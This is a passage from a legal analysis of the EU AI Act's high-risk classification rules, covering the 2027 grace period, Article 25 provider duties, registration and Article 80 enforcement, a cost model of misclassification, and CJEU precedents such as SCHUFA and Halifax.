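The housing-benefit system has a firm deadline of 2 August 2030 because public authorities use it. AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems have their own deadline of 31 December 2030 if they were in use before 2 August 2027. The wording of the deadline for public authorities may leave a gap, because Article 111(2) refers only to systems "intended to be used by public authorities", while the Annex III entries on public bodies also cover private firms acting on their behalf. A provider that sells a benefits system only to private contractors could argue that the deadline does not apply to it. A court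 might well reject that argument, given the purpose of the deadline.

### Monthly updates

How long the grace period lasts depends on what counts as a "significant change" in design. If every update counted, the period would be short, because a hiring tool that was never updated after 2027 would soon be hard to sell. If hardly any counted, a provider could keep updating a product for decades without the rules applying to it.

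Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. This definition is hard to apply to an old hiring tool, which has never had a conformity assessment. An authority has no list of planned changes to check, and cannot easily show that an update affected compliance with requirements the tool never had to meet. Article 43(4) allows for changes in systems that keep learning after sale, but only if the provider set them out in the initial assessment.

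An authority could instead compare the updated tool with the version on sale on 2 December 2027 to see whether the risk has grown. Schnurr finds a similar idea in the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. Under the guide, a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the risk beyond what the original risk assessment covered. The comparison requires a copy of the old version or good records of how it performed. The provider may have neither, because the grace period frees it from the Act's documentation duties.

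In a normal year, the maker of an applicant-ranking tool might retrain the model every month on recent applications, adjust the weight it gives to experience, and replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Schnurr treats each of these changes as an uncertain case for a system that has been assessed, and they are more uncertain for one that hasn't. Replacing the model looks like the clearest change of design, since it can alter every ranking the tool produces. But a provider could plan ahead by describing its design in 2027 as an interface, a database and "a language model", and later claim that a new model leaves that design unchanged.

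Small updates can also add up. Suppose that in December 2027 a tool shortlists 30% of female applicants and 30% of male applicants, and that each monthly update lowers the women's rate by half a percentage point. After two years, the tool shortlists only 18% of the women. An authority that compares each version with the previous one would never find a significant change, so the starting version has to be the benchmark. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the Commission department that prepares this guidance, could consider a periodic check of whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification. He would otherwise leave routine updates outside the rules, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. The CERRE series in which he published received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in light rules on updates. CERRE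 states that the views are the author's own.

The fear that providers will stop improving their systems is reasonable, and the grace period strengthens it. A provider that discovers its old tool underrates women may have to redesign the model to correct this. The definition of a substantial modification makes no exception for improvements, so the repair could bring in every duty at once, while the biased version stays exempt. An honest provider might make the repair anyway, but a less scrupulous one could cite the law as a reason to wait.

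EU medical-device law is a closer model than most because its transitional rule for older devices also depends on whether a device has changed significantly. According to Schnurr, the official guidance on that rule gives examples of software changes that count as significant and ones that do not, with a flowchart for deciding. The European Commission has no comparable guidance for AI yet. In its draft guidelines, it restates Article 111(2) with the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 and does not explain what a significant change is.

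### When the customer becomes the provider

A provider that leaves the high-risk use to its customers relies on Article 25. Under that article, a deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

In an easy case from Schnurr, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a tool that sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a purpose listed in Annex III, even though it hasn't altered the system itself.

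The outcome is less clear when a company licenses the same chat system for all its staff. In Schnurr's example, recruiters still rank the candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Nobody at the company has decided to deploy AI in hiring. If the recruiters' use is enough to trigger Article 25, a great many employers will become providers without noticing. Otherwise, the applicants get no protection from the high-risk rules, because the original provider excluded hiring and the employer never changed the purpose.

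A system's intended purpose also depends on documents, and a recruiter who types a question into a chat window doesn't change any of them. An authority could reasonably decide that an employer changes the purpose when it tells recruiters to compare candidates with the assistant or gives them a shared prompt. That test is workable, but it favours employers that write nothing down. A company with a careful internal policy on using the assistant in recruitment might become a provider, while one whose managers ignore such use might not.

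An employer that becomes a provider will struggle to meet the duties. A supermarket chain that rents a chatbot, for example, has never seen the training data and cannot inspect the model, so it can hardly check the data or document the model. Article 25(2) obliges the original provider to help, unless that provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

The same exclusion therefore helps keep a chatbot off the Annex III list and frees the company from helping a customer that ignores it. The 2026 amendment strengthens the incentive to include the exclusion, because it made breaches of the duty to help punishable by fines, and a company with the exclusion in its terms has no such duty. Schnurr points out that the component suppliers' duty in Article 25(4) has no equivalent waiver, so the company might still owe some help if its chatbot counts as a component of the employer's system. He considers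 that question open, along with whether an exclusion needs technical safeguards to be effective.

There is still a good argument for making the customer responsible. The employer chose to use the chatbot on applicants, knows which jobs are at stake, and can stop at any time. A chatbot company with millions of users may have no way of knowing which of them are recruiters. Article 25 may also deter employers from using chatbots this way. An employer that understands it would have to certify the chatbot may decide to buy a hiring tool that its provider has already certified, which would give applicants the protection legislators intended. This depends on employers knowing the rule and expecting someone to enforce it. A large bank's lawyers will know the rule, but a small employer, such as a restaurant owner who pastes a few CVs into a chatbot, almost certainly won't.

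An employer could combine this route with the grace period by setting up its own CV-ranking prompt on a general chatbot in November 2027. It would arguably have put a high-risk system into service before the deadline, and could keep using it until the design changes significantly. But monthly changes to the chatbot, which the employer does not control, might end the grace period without the employer knowing.

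The European Commission has promised guidance on most of these questions. Its May draft mentions separate guidelines on Article 25, and its planning notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists guidelines on substantial modification. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Schnurr wants the guidance to cover systems that staff gradually come to use for high-risk purposes without anyone deciding that they should. This is probably how general chatbots in personnel departments usually come to be used for such purposes.

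## Who would notice a wrong classification, and what would it cost the provider?

A provider that misclassifies its system saves money only until somebody corrects the classification. Suppose a company's software writes an eighty-word summary of each job application, and the company treats this as preparatory work that is exempt under Article 6(3). The summaries contain phrases such as "limited leadership experience", so the tool profiles applicants and cannot be exempt. The company can read the summaries at any time, but an inspector, a customer or a rejected applicant first needs a reason to look.

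### The assessment and the database entry

Before selling the tool, the company must write down why it considers the tool exempt and hand over this assessment if a national authority asks. The Act gives applicants and customers no right to see it.

The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years. Article 6(4) does not specify how long the provider of an exempt system must keep its assessment, or whether the provider must revise it when the product changes.

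The company must also register itself and the tool in a mostly public database run by the Commission. In 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this duty for exempt systems. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European Digital Rights and eight other organisations, calls that one of the most dangerous and incoherent parts of the proposal. Authorities could still have requested a provider's written assessment, but they would not necessarily have known which providers had exempted themselves. This objection is hard to answer, because officials cannot request a document about a product they do not know exists.

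The 2026 amendment kept the duty to register exempt systems but shortened the entry. It deleted two of the nine points in the original list, which Springlex's *Annex VIII* (2024) reproduces. Point 7 required "a short summary of the grounds" for treating the system as not high-risk. Point 9 required the provider to name any member states where it had placed the system on the market, put it into service or made it available.

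The entry for the summary tool will therefore still show the company's name and contact details, the product's trade name and intended purpose, whether it is on sale, and which of the four conditions the company relies on. The public will be able to see that the company considers its tool preparatory, but not its reasons or whether employers in Portugal can buy the tool.

In recital 22 of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council say they wanted to reduce costs and make registration more proportionate. They also call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The saving looks very small, because a provider has to write the full assessment anyway. A short summary of it might take an hour, and a company normally knows which countries it sells to.

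The summaries would have been useful evidence even if many were boilerplate. If the providers of two hundred hiring tools had given the same sentence as their reason, a researcher could have found that in an afternoon. The best defence of deleting the summaries is that many would have been boilerplate, and that an authority can still get the full reasoning on request.

EDRi warns that the shorter entry will make it hard for human-rights groups to track systems from one member state to another. Authorities will also be affected, since a Portuguese inspector, for example, can no longer use the database to find the exempt hiring tools on the Portuguese market. Providers of high-risk systems must still list the countries where their systems are available, so tools whose providers claimed an exemption will be harder to locate than tools whose providers accepted the duties.

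Entries for exempt systems in law enforcement, migration and border control contain even less. They go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and they don't state which exemption condition the provider claimed or why. The amended Act still requires these entries to include point 9, although point 9 no longer exists.

A company that calls the same product a "document assistant" and places it outside Annex III writes no assessment and registers nothing. If a hiring tool is missing from the database, an outsider therefore can't tell whether it is lawfully off the list or its maker misread the list or ignored the law.

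### From suspicion to correction

Article 80 governs what an authority does when it doubts an exemption. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, the provision took effect on 2 August 2026, but authorities will have nothing to apply it to until the classification rules start in December 2027.

If a market surveillance authority has "sufficient reason" to consider an exempt system high-risk, it must evaluate the system. The Act does not define sufficient reason, but a complaint with a few of the tool's summaries attached would probably be enough. The authority may also use the database to carry out its own checks, though it does not have to check any particular number of entries.

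The authority evaluates the tool against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. This gives the guidelines more practical force than their non-binding status suggests. If the final version included an example of an exempt summary tool, an inspector would find it hard to classify a similar product as high-risk, even if a court later might.

Authorities could have difficulty getting evidence. Article 74 gives them full access to the provider's documentation and training data for high-risk systems, and in some cases to the source code. The company could argue that its tool is not high-risk and that inspectors must prove otherwise before they get this access. The authority would answer that it also has general powers under the EU's market surveillance regulation. It may not need the source code for this tool, because an inspector could upload twenty invented CVs and see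 whether the summaries judge the candidates.

If the authority finds that the tool is high-risk, it orders the company to bring the tool into compliance by a date the authority chooses. Article 80 sets no latest date, whereas Article 79, the procedure for systems that present a risk, gives companies at most 15 working days to correct a breach. A longer period makes sense here because no company could set up risk management, test for bias and write the technical documentation in three weeks. But unless the authority also tells the company to stop selling the tool, recruiters may go on using the summaries for months.

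If employers in other countries use the tool, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states, and the company must correct every copy it has made available in the EU. If the company fails to act in time, it faces a fine, and the authority must take provisional measures to ban or restrict the tool on its national market, or withdraw or recall it. Other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. The measure counts as justified unless one of them does, in which case the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide.

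One active authority could therefore settle a product's classification for the whole EU, which partly makes up for inactive authorities elsewhere. For example, one well-run investigation in Denmark might be enough to protect applicants in Spain.

However, the wording of Article 80 covers only systems that a provider has classified as not high-risk under Article 6(3), a provision the maker of the "document assistant" never used. An authority would probably have to act against this company under its general powers or under Article 79, which requires reason to believe that the system presents a risk. If the authority succeeds under Article 79, the company gets at most 15 working days, less than a company that openly claimed an exemption. This gives companies that expect an inspection a modest incentive to register.

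### Does a fine depend on intent?

Under Article 80, a provider is subject to a fine in two cases. The first is when it does not bring its system into compliance by the deadline, whatever its motives. The second is when the authority establishes that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. In the second case the authority has to prove that purpose, and a company with a plausible legal opinion in its files will say that it made a mistake.

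A company that made an honest mistake and corrected it on time therefore seems to avoid both fines. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 80* page gives the same impression, since it mentions fines only as the alternative to complying and taking corrective action.

But an authority could also rely on Article 99, the general penalties article. It allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 16, which lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems. The summary tool was high-risk from the start, so its maker has been in breach since the first sale, even if it believed otherwise. Under Article 99, authorities must also consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they decide whether to fine and how much, which would make little sense if they could fine only intentional breaches.

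The company's lawyer can reasonably reply that legislators had no need for a separate rule about circumvention if every wrong classification already exposed a provider to a fine. On this reading, Article 80 deliberately gives honest providers one chance to correct a mistake. The structure of Article 80 supports the company's reading, though the wording of Article 99 favours the authority. No court has had to choose between them yet. The choice matters a great deal because proof of intent will be rare. It is most likely to come from internal messages, or from a manual that the company rewrote without changing the code.

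Suppose the company's tool only converted CVs into plain text and really was exempt, but the company never wrote an assessment or registered. It would have broken Articles 6(4) and 49(2), but neither is on Article 99(4)'s list of breaches that carry the €15 million maximum fine. That list does include Article 16, which contains a registration duty, but the duty applies only to high-risk systems.

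Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act. They may choose warnings or other non-monetary measures instead of fines, so the penalty for not registering an exempt system could vary by country. An authority can also order a provider to complete a missing registration, but that does little to deter a company that is willing to register once asked.

The amendment is stricter for providers that the AI Office supervises. For them, the European Parliament and Council extended the maximum fine of €15 million or 3% to every infringement, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". A company that the Office supervises could therefore face a large fine for a missing entry, while a competitor under national supervision might receive a letter.

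A provider risks more by giving an authority a false answer than by omitting a database entry. Anyone who gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. If an authority asks the summary tool's maker for its written assessment, and the maker supplies one stating that the tool evaluates nobody, the maker may have committed a second infringement that is easier to prove than circumvention. The rule covers only replies to requests, so it does not apply to a misleading database entry that no authority asked about.

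### Who supervises the tool?

Who would notice a wrongly classified AI system depends partly on who developed the model inside it. If the provider uses a language model from another firm, a national authority supervises the system. If the provider developed the model itself, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer, the AI Office normally has exclusive competence. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

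National authorities still supervise several areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, even when one company makes both the model and the system. They also supervise most employers that use hiring tools. The AI Office could therefore supervise the chatbot that a recruiter uses to compare candidates, while a national authority supervises the recruiter's employer.

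A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. It can enter business premises, order a company to explain its system and impose daily penalties. It can also close the case by accepting binding commitments from the company, which may be the quickest way to protect applicants but probably makes a fine less likely. The Office must publish its decisions with the company's name. For a firm that sells to personnel departments, that publicity could cost more than a small fine.

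The national authorities may not be ready. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to publish contact details for them, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still gave delays in setting them up as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Act requires the authorities to have a "sufficient number" of staff with an in-depth understanding of subjects including AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but sets no figure.

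The amendment likewise entitles the AI Office to adequate resources, but the funding is subject to the normal EU budget procedure and so is not guaranteed. Member states must report on their authorities' staff and finances every two years. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the rules apply. If they show serious shortages, authorities will have little time to recruit specialists, whom AI companies also want to hire.

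### Who else might notice?

A small authority will depend on others to report suspicious products. Anyone with grounds to think a provider has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. But most rejected job applicants do not know which software the employer used, so they are unlikely to have such grounds.

The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. If the summary tool is legally high-risk, a rejected applicant has this right whatever the provider wrote in its assessment. But the employer has probably relied on that assessment, and will tell her that the tool is exempt and she has no right to an explanation under the Act. The wrong classification makes it harder for her to get the information that would expose it.

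Incident reports have a similar limit. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider that calls its system exempt will do neither. If the summary tool routinely omits the qualifications of applicants with foreign degrees, nobody has to collect the data that would reveal the omissions.

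Competitors may be better than job applicants at detecting a wrong classification. A company that has paid to certify its own hiring tool loses sales to an uncertified one, knows the rules, and can buy a subscription to the other tool under another name. Companies can file complaints, as individuals can. A competitor might complain about an honest exemption to cause trouble, so an authority will have to check its allegations.

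The company's own staff know even more. An engineer may have seen the instruction that tells the model to assess leadership, and a sales assistant may have heard colleagues promise recruiters a shortlist. EU whistleblower law protects people who report infringements of the Act. They are also the most likely source of proof that the company meant to circumvent the rules.

Equality bodies and other public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can also obtain documents that exist under the Act when they investigate a pattern of rejections. The amendment routes these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider or employer where necessary. EDRi counts this access among the safeguards that the amendment weakens or complicates.

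The criticism seems fair about speed, since the equality body now depends on a second office that may be short of staff. But that office must help without undue delay, and the equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to question the employer directly. The larger problem is that a provider that claims its system is off the list may have no documents for either body to obtain.

Buyers could check a tool before anyone applies for a job through it. An employer that uses a high-risk system has its own duties, and breaching them carries the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. A careful personnel department will therefore ask for the provider's written assessment and make it a condition of the contract. But an exempt tool spares buyers those duties, so some will prefer not to ask for the assessment. A public authority, for example, must register its use of a high-risk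 system but not of an exempt one.

### Does misclassification pay?

A provider that considers only money will compare two amounts. Let *C* be the cost of compliance that it avoids by misclassifying its system. Let *p* be the probability that an authority catches it, *F* the fine, and *R* the cost of putting things right, which includes doing the compliance work late, refunding customers and losing sales. Misclassification pays if

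*C* > *p* × (*F* + *R*).

The break-even detection rate is therefore *C* ÷ (*F* + *R*). If authorities catch misclassified systems more often than that, a provider loses money on average by cheating.

Article 99 caps fines at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, except that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized enterprises. The amendment extended this exception to "small mid-caps", which EDRi describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover under €150 million.

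The turnovers and costs in the table are assumptions, chosen only to show how the calculation works. They cover the first five years of sales. The repair cost is twice the compliance cost for each firm, so that only the fine makes the results differ.

| | Small firm | Small mid-cap | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover (assumed) | €2 million | €140 million | €5 billion |
| Compliance cost avoided (assumed) | €100,000 | €400,000 | €1 million |
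| Repair cost if caught (assumed) | €200,000 | €800,000 | €2 million |
| Maximum fine under Article 99(4) | €60,000 | €4.2 million | €150 million |
| Break-even rate with the maximum fine | 38% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Break-even rate with a tenth of the maximum | 49% | 33% | 6% |
| Break-even rate with no fine | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On these figures, a large firm that expected a fine close to the maximum would lose money on average by cheating, even if authorities caught only one in a hundred such firms over five years. The threat of a fine makes little difference to the small firm. Its maximum fine is €60,000, less than the compliance work would have cost, so even the full fine only lowers the break-even rate from 50% to 38%.

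Suppose an authority evaluated 60 systems a year, chosen at random from an assumed 2,000 on its market, and always classified them correctly. A misclassified system would then have a 3% chance of discovery each year and about a 14% chance over five years. That risk would deter the large firm even if it expected only a tenth of the maximum fine. It would deter the mid-cap only if it expected at least about half the maximum, and it would not deter the small firm at all.

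Complaints could make badly behaved providers considerably more likely to be checked, because an authority that follows up complaints does not choose whom to check at random. This would apply mainly to well-known products with many users. A small firm that sells an obscure tool to forty employers has less to fear from both complaints and fines.

The amendment weakens the mid-cap's incentive to comply in one way and strengthens it in another. It cuts the company's maximum fine from €15 million to €4.2 million, which raises the break-even rate from about 2.5% to 8%, so authorities must now catch about three times as many such companies to deter them. But it also makes compliance cheaper, so companies gain less by avoiding it. Small firms and mid-caps can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and small firms with no linked companies can simplify parts of their quality management.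 If these measures reduced the small firm's compliance cost to €20,000 and its repair cost to €40,000, its break-even rate with the maximum fine would fall from 38% to 20%.

EDRi objects to treating a company's size as a proxy for the risk of its AI, since a firm with a few hundred employees can develop systems for surveillance or exclusion. This is a strong objection to the lower fines. A small provider with popular software can screen as many applicants as a large one, and its modest turnover doesn't reduce the harm to a rejected applicant. But a €15 million fine is many times what would bankrupt the small firm in the table, and few authorities would impose it for a summary tool, so a lower maximum may be easier to use.

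The row for no fine matters most if courts decide that Article 80 lets providers correct honest mistakes without a fine. The 50% in that row depends on the assumption that repairs cost twice as much as complying in the first place. A company with patient customers may be able to do the same work later at no extra cost. In that case *R* equals *C*, *F* is zero, and the break-even rate is 100%. The company loses nothing by claiming the exemption, even if an authority is certain to catch it, and it can spend the money on something else for some years. An authority would then have to prove circumvention, or wait for the company to miss a deadline, before a classification error cost the company anything.

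Authorities can reduce this advantage where they do have the power to fine. Article 99 lists the financial benefits of an infringement among the factors they should consider. A fine equal to the compliance cost avoided is too low to deter when detection is uncertain. With *F* equal to *C* and *R* twice *C*, authorities would have to catch one offender in three to deter evasion. To deter a company with a 14% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be about five times the amount saved. The legal maximum permits this for the mid-cap and the large firm, but not for the small one.

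These calculations apply only to unlawful misclassification. A company that leaves the high-risk class lawfully, such as by selling the first copy of its tool in November 2027, pays no fine even if an authority investigates closely. Its main risk is that a court later interprets the rule differently. Higher fines and more inspectors would therefore move some providers from misclassification to lawful avoidance, and better legal advice would move others.

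### Why some providers will want the label

A provider may also accept the high-risk duties when it doesn't have to. The simplest reason is that its customers insist. If the small firm earns a profit of €5,000 a year from each employer that uses its tool, losing four customers would cost it €100,000 over five years, which is everything it saved by claiming the exemption. So if a few banks and hospitals refuse to buy hiring software without high-risk documentation, the firm will want its tool classified as high-risk even if no regulator ever inspects it.

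Customers' demands for proof of correct classification probably work best for expensive tools and large buyers. A hospital group has a legal department and may fear a discrimination claim more than the AI Act. A garage owner who pays €30 a month to sort applications for one vacancy is unlikely to ask for a conformity declaration. Small providers with small customers thus have the least reason to classify their tools correctly, since they face little pressure from either fines or buyers.

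A large provider facing a maximum fine of €150 million may instead decide that a doubtful exemption is not worth defending, particularly if it already runs the required risk and quality processes for another product. Adding a summary tool to those processes may cost it much less than the €1 million in the table. Choosing caution protects applicants, but it also means that some harmless tools will carry duties that the legislators did not intend for them.

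Large companies will therefore probably declare too many systems high-risk and use lawful means when they try to avoid the classification, while most of the plainly wrong exemptions will come from small firms with little-known products. An authority that checked the best-known hiring tools first could easily find few errors and wrongly conclude that providers were classifying their systems honestly.

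## Would courts read the categories by their purpose?

A company that disagrees with an authority about its hiring tool can take the dispute to a national court. If the outcome depends on what the AI Act means, that court can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) for an interpretation. The national court then applies that interpretation to the tool.

No court has ruled on an Annex III classification, because the rules do not apply until December 2027. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a study of the Act's accuracy and transparency rules, uses no case law for the same reason. The best available evidence comes from older judgments on data protection, customs, tax and medical devices.

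### Wording, context and purpose

The CJEU normally interprets a provision by considering its wording, its context (including the surrounding articles and the recitals), and the objectives of the law it belongs to, as it repeated in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The Court also tends to read exceptions narrowly, which is why the Commission tells providers to read the exemptions in Article 6(3) narrowly too.

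Suppose a company claims that its CV summaries are "preparatory" because the recruiter reads them before deciding. That fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But the Court would also see that, under Article 6, every system that profiles people stays high-risk and an exempt system should not materially influence decisions. A summary that calls an applicant a weak leader is hard to reconcile with either rule. A provider therefore takes a risk if it relies on the ordinary meaning alone.

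Providers can also argue from purpose. The European Commission describes the Act as a law to promote innovation and the uptake of AI, as well as to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could fairly argue that legislators added Article 6(3) to free harmless software from the high-risk duties, and that reading it very narrowly would defeat that aim.

### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a private German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sends the scores to its business customers. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

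OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ took her case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU about Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA's scoring would fall outside the article if the lender alone had made a decision.

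The CJEU considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

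Because three parties were involved, the judges also saw a risk that Article 22 could be circumvented if they treated the score as a mere "preparatory act" and only the bank's refusal as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might owe OQ an explanation but generally could not give one, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

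Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a legal commentary, notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

### From credit scores to CV summaries

On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published an opinion on how it would affect AI. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies because both often do preparatory work.

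The SCHUFA judgment adds little for credit scores under the AI Act, since Annex III lists credit scoring and the profiling rule blocks any exemption. It matters more for tools such as the CV summary, whose provider says the tool evaluates nobody and leaves the decision to the recruiter. SCHUFA involved the same division of labour and the same gap in protection. If the tool is exempt, a rejected applicant has no right to an explanation under the Act, and the employer may not know why the summary left out her nursing diploma.

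Suppose an authority finds that recruiters reject 95% of applicants whose summaries mention "limited experience", and 50% of similar applicants whose summaries do not. The recruiters draw strongly on the summary, much as the banks did on the score, so a court would probably not accept that the tool only prepares their decision. If the figures were 55% and 50%, SCHUFA would be a weaker precedent. The summary might still have a material influence, because the Act's definition requires only an effect on the substance and outcome of a decision, not a determining role.

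A provider could reasonably reply that the AI Act expressly exempts preparatory tasks, and that judges cannot interpret that exemption out of existence. The Court was free to reject the idea in SCHUFA because Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention preparatory acts. The provider could also argue that the legislators kept the exemption deliberately. Negotiators agreed on the wording in October 2023, some weeks before the judgment, but the legislators formally adopted it in June 2024, when they could have known about SCHUFA. An authority could answer that the legislators expected courts to read "preparatory" in the light of the judgment. Neither argument about the legislators' intent proves much, because there is no sign that anyone considered the question.

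The provider could also reply that the Court looked at how banks actually used the scores, whereas the AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. An authority would need to show that the provider intended recruiters to use the system as they did, perhaps by pointing to a sales presentation that promised employers a faster shortlist.

SCHUFA is therefore most likely to influence borderline cases. It gives a court good reason not to call a task preparatory when the task's result nearly always determines the final decision, but no reason to deny the exemption to a tool that only converts scanned CVs into text.

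### Potato starch and abuse of law

EU courts have a doctrine of "abuse" for cases in which a company follows the wording of a law but evades its purpose. The legal scholar De la Feria (2008) writes that the CJEU once used terms such as "avoidance", "evasion" and "circumvention" almost interchangeably, and has consistently used "abuse" only since a judgment about starch.

That judgment is the CJEU's *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000). In 1987 a German company exported starch products to Switzerland and collected export refunds, a subsidy for goods that leave the European Community. The two Swiss buyers had the same address and managers. As soon as the goods had cleared Swiss customs, they were sent back unaltered to Germany or Italy by the same means of transport. The round trip was profitable because the refunds were high and the import duties low. German customs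 demanded about DM 320,000 back.

The CJEU accepted that the company had met all the formal conditions for the refunds, but held that it could still lose them if two tests were met. The objective test is met if the purpose of the rules was not achieved despite formal compliance. The subjective test is met if the company intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it. Collusion between seller and buyer would be evidence of that intention.

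The CJEU's *Halifax and Others* (2006) extended the doctrine to value added tax. Halifax, a British bank, could recover little of the tax on its building costs because most banking services are exempt. It had companies it controlled take part in the building project so that they could deduct the tax in full. According to the tribunal that heard the case, Halifax paid for everything with interest-free funds and occupied the sites throughout.

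The Court held that these transactions were real supplies, even if their only aim was to save tax. But Halifax could not deduct the tax if the result was contrary to the purpose of the rules and objective factors showed that saving tax was the essential aim. The Court added that businesses may choose a structure that limits their tax, and that the doctrine does not apply where the activity may have another explanation.

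National courts have had to decide how such findings affect corporate groups. In *Milk Supplies Ltd v Department for Environment Food and Rural Affairs* (2010), the Court of Appeal in London heard a case about subsidiaries that had received export refunds through an abuse of rights.

### Could the doctrine reach an AI classification?

The clearest candidate is a sham first sale. Suppose a company gives an unfinished ranking program to its founder's brother on 30 November 2027, two days before the high-risk rules start. The brother, who runs a small bakery, never installs it. The company then claims that its program was already on the market and sells thousands of copies without the duties. Legislators wanted to spare products that were genuinely on sale, and this one was not, so the objective test is met. The brother's unused copy is good evidence of intent. The case resembles that of the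 starch that was taken across the Swiss border only to be brought back. By contrast, a company that hurries to launch a finished product in November is using the transitional rule as the legislators wrote it.

Abuse would be harder to prove when a company has split a system, as when the maker of the housing-benefit program divides it into four tools under separate contracts. If internal emails show that the lawyers drew the lines between the tools, both tests may be met. But the company can say that small programs are easier to maintain and that some customers need only one of them. Software firms do build products in modules for these reasons, so the company can easily find the "other explanation" that *Halifax* allows.

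The doctrine probably does not apply to a company that simply stays off the list. In both judgments, the company claimed a refund or a deduction under EU law, and the Court refused it. A provider that invokes Article 6(3) or the grace period also claims a benefit, though a release from duties is less obviously an "advantage" than money. A provider that sells personality scores to car insurers claims no benefit from EU law and has only chosen an unregulated market, much as a taxpayer may choose an untaxed investment.

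The doctrine is also a weak deterrent. In *Halifax*, the CJEU told national authorities to disregard the abusive transactions and demand the tax back. It ruled out a penalty, which would need "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". A court could likewise treat the four benefit tools as one high-risk system, and the company would then have to meet the duties it had avoided. Article 80, which allows fines for misclassification meant to circumvent the rules, might provide the legal basis for a penalty. But the company would reply that its classification was correct until the court treated the tools as one system.

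### What the maker says the product is for

EU medical-device law is a closer precedent for the Annex III list because it defines "intended purpose" in similar terms, based on the maker's labels, instructions and promotional material.

*Brain Products* concerned ActiveTwo, a device that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Its maker, BioSemi, sold it to researchers. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), the CJEU held that such a product falls outside the medical-device rules if its manufacturer does not intend it for a medical purpose, even though it otherwise meets the definition.

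The judgment favours the maker of a general assistant that could rank job applicants but is consistently presented by its maker as a tool for drafting letters, because what a product can do is not enough to classify it. It is less helpful to the maker of a program that only ranks applicants. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports the opinion of the Advocate General, who advises the Court, that a product that by its nature has only medical uses is a medical device whatever its maker calls it. A commentator quoted by Hospital Pharmacy Europe later pointed out that it remained to be seen how courts would treat such a product.

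In *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), the CJEU applied the same approach to software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. The Court required a specifically medical purpose, defined by the manufacturer, and held that use in a hospital is not enough. It then looked at what the software did. A program is a medical device if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of dangerous combinations, but not if it only stores, collects or transmits data.

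That line resembles the AI Act's line between procedural tasks and evaluation, and it suggests that the Court can distinguish filing from judgement even when one product does both. A provider could also use *Snitem* to defend splitting a system into modules, because the Court held that only the modules that meet the definition need certification. The precedent helps the provider less when the modules together produce a result that none produces alone, such as a benefit claimant's income.

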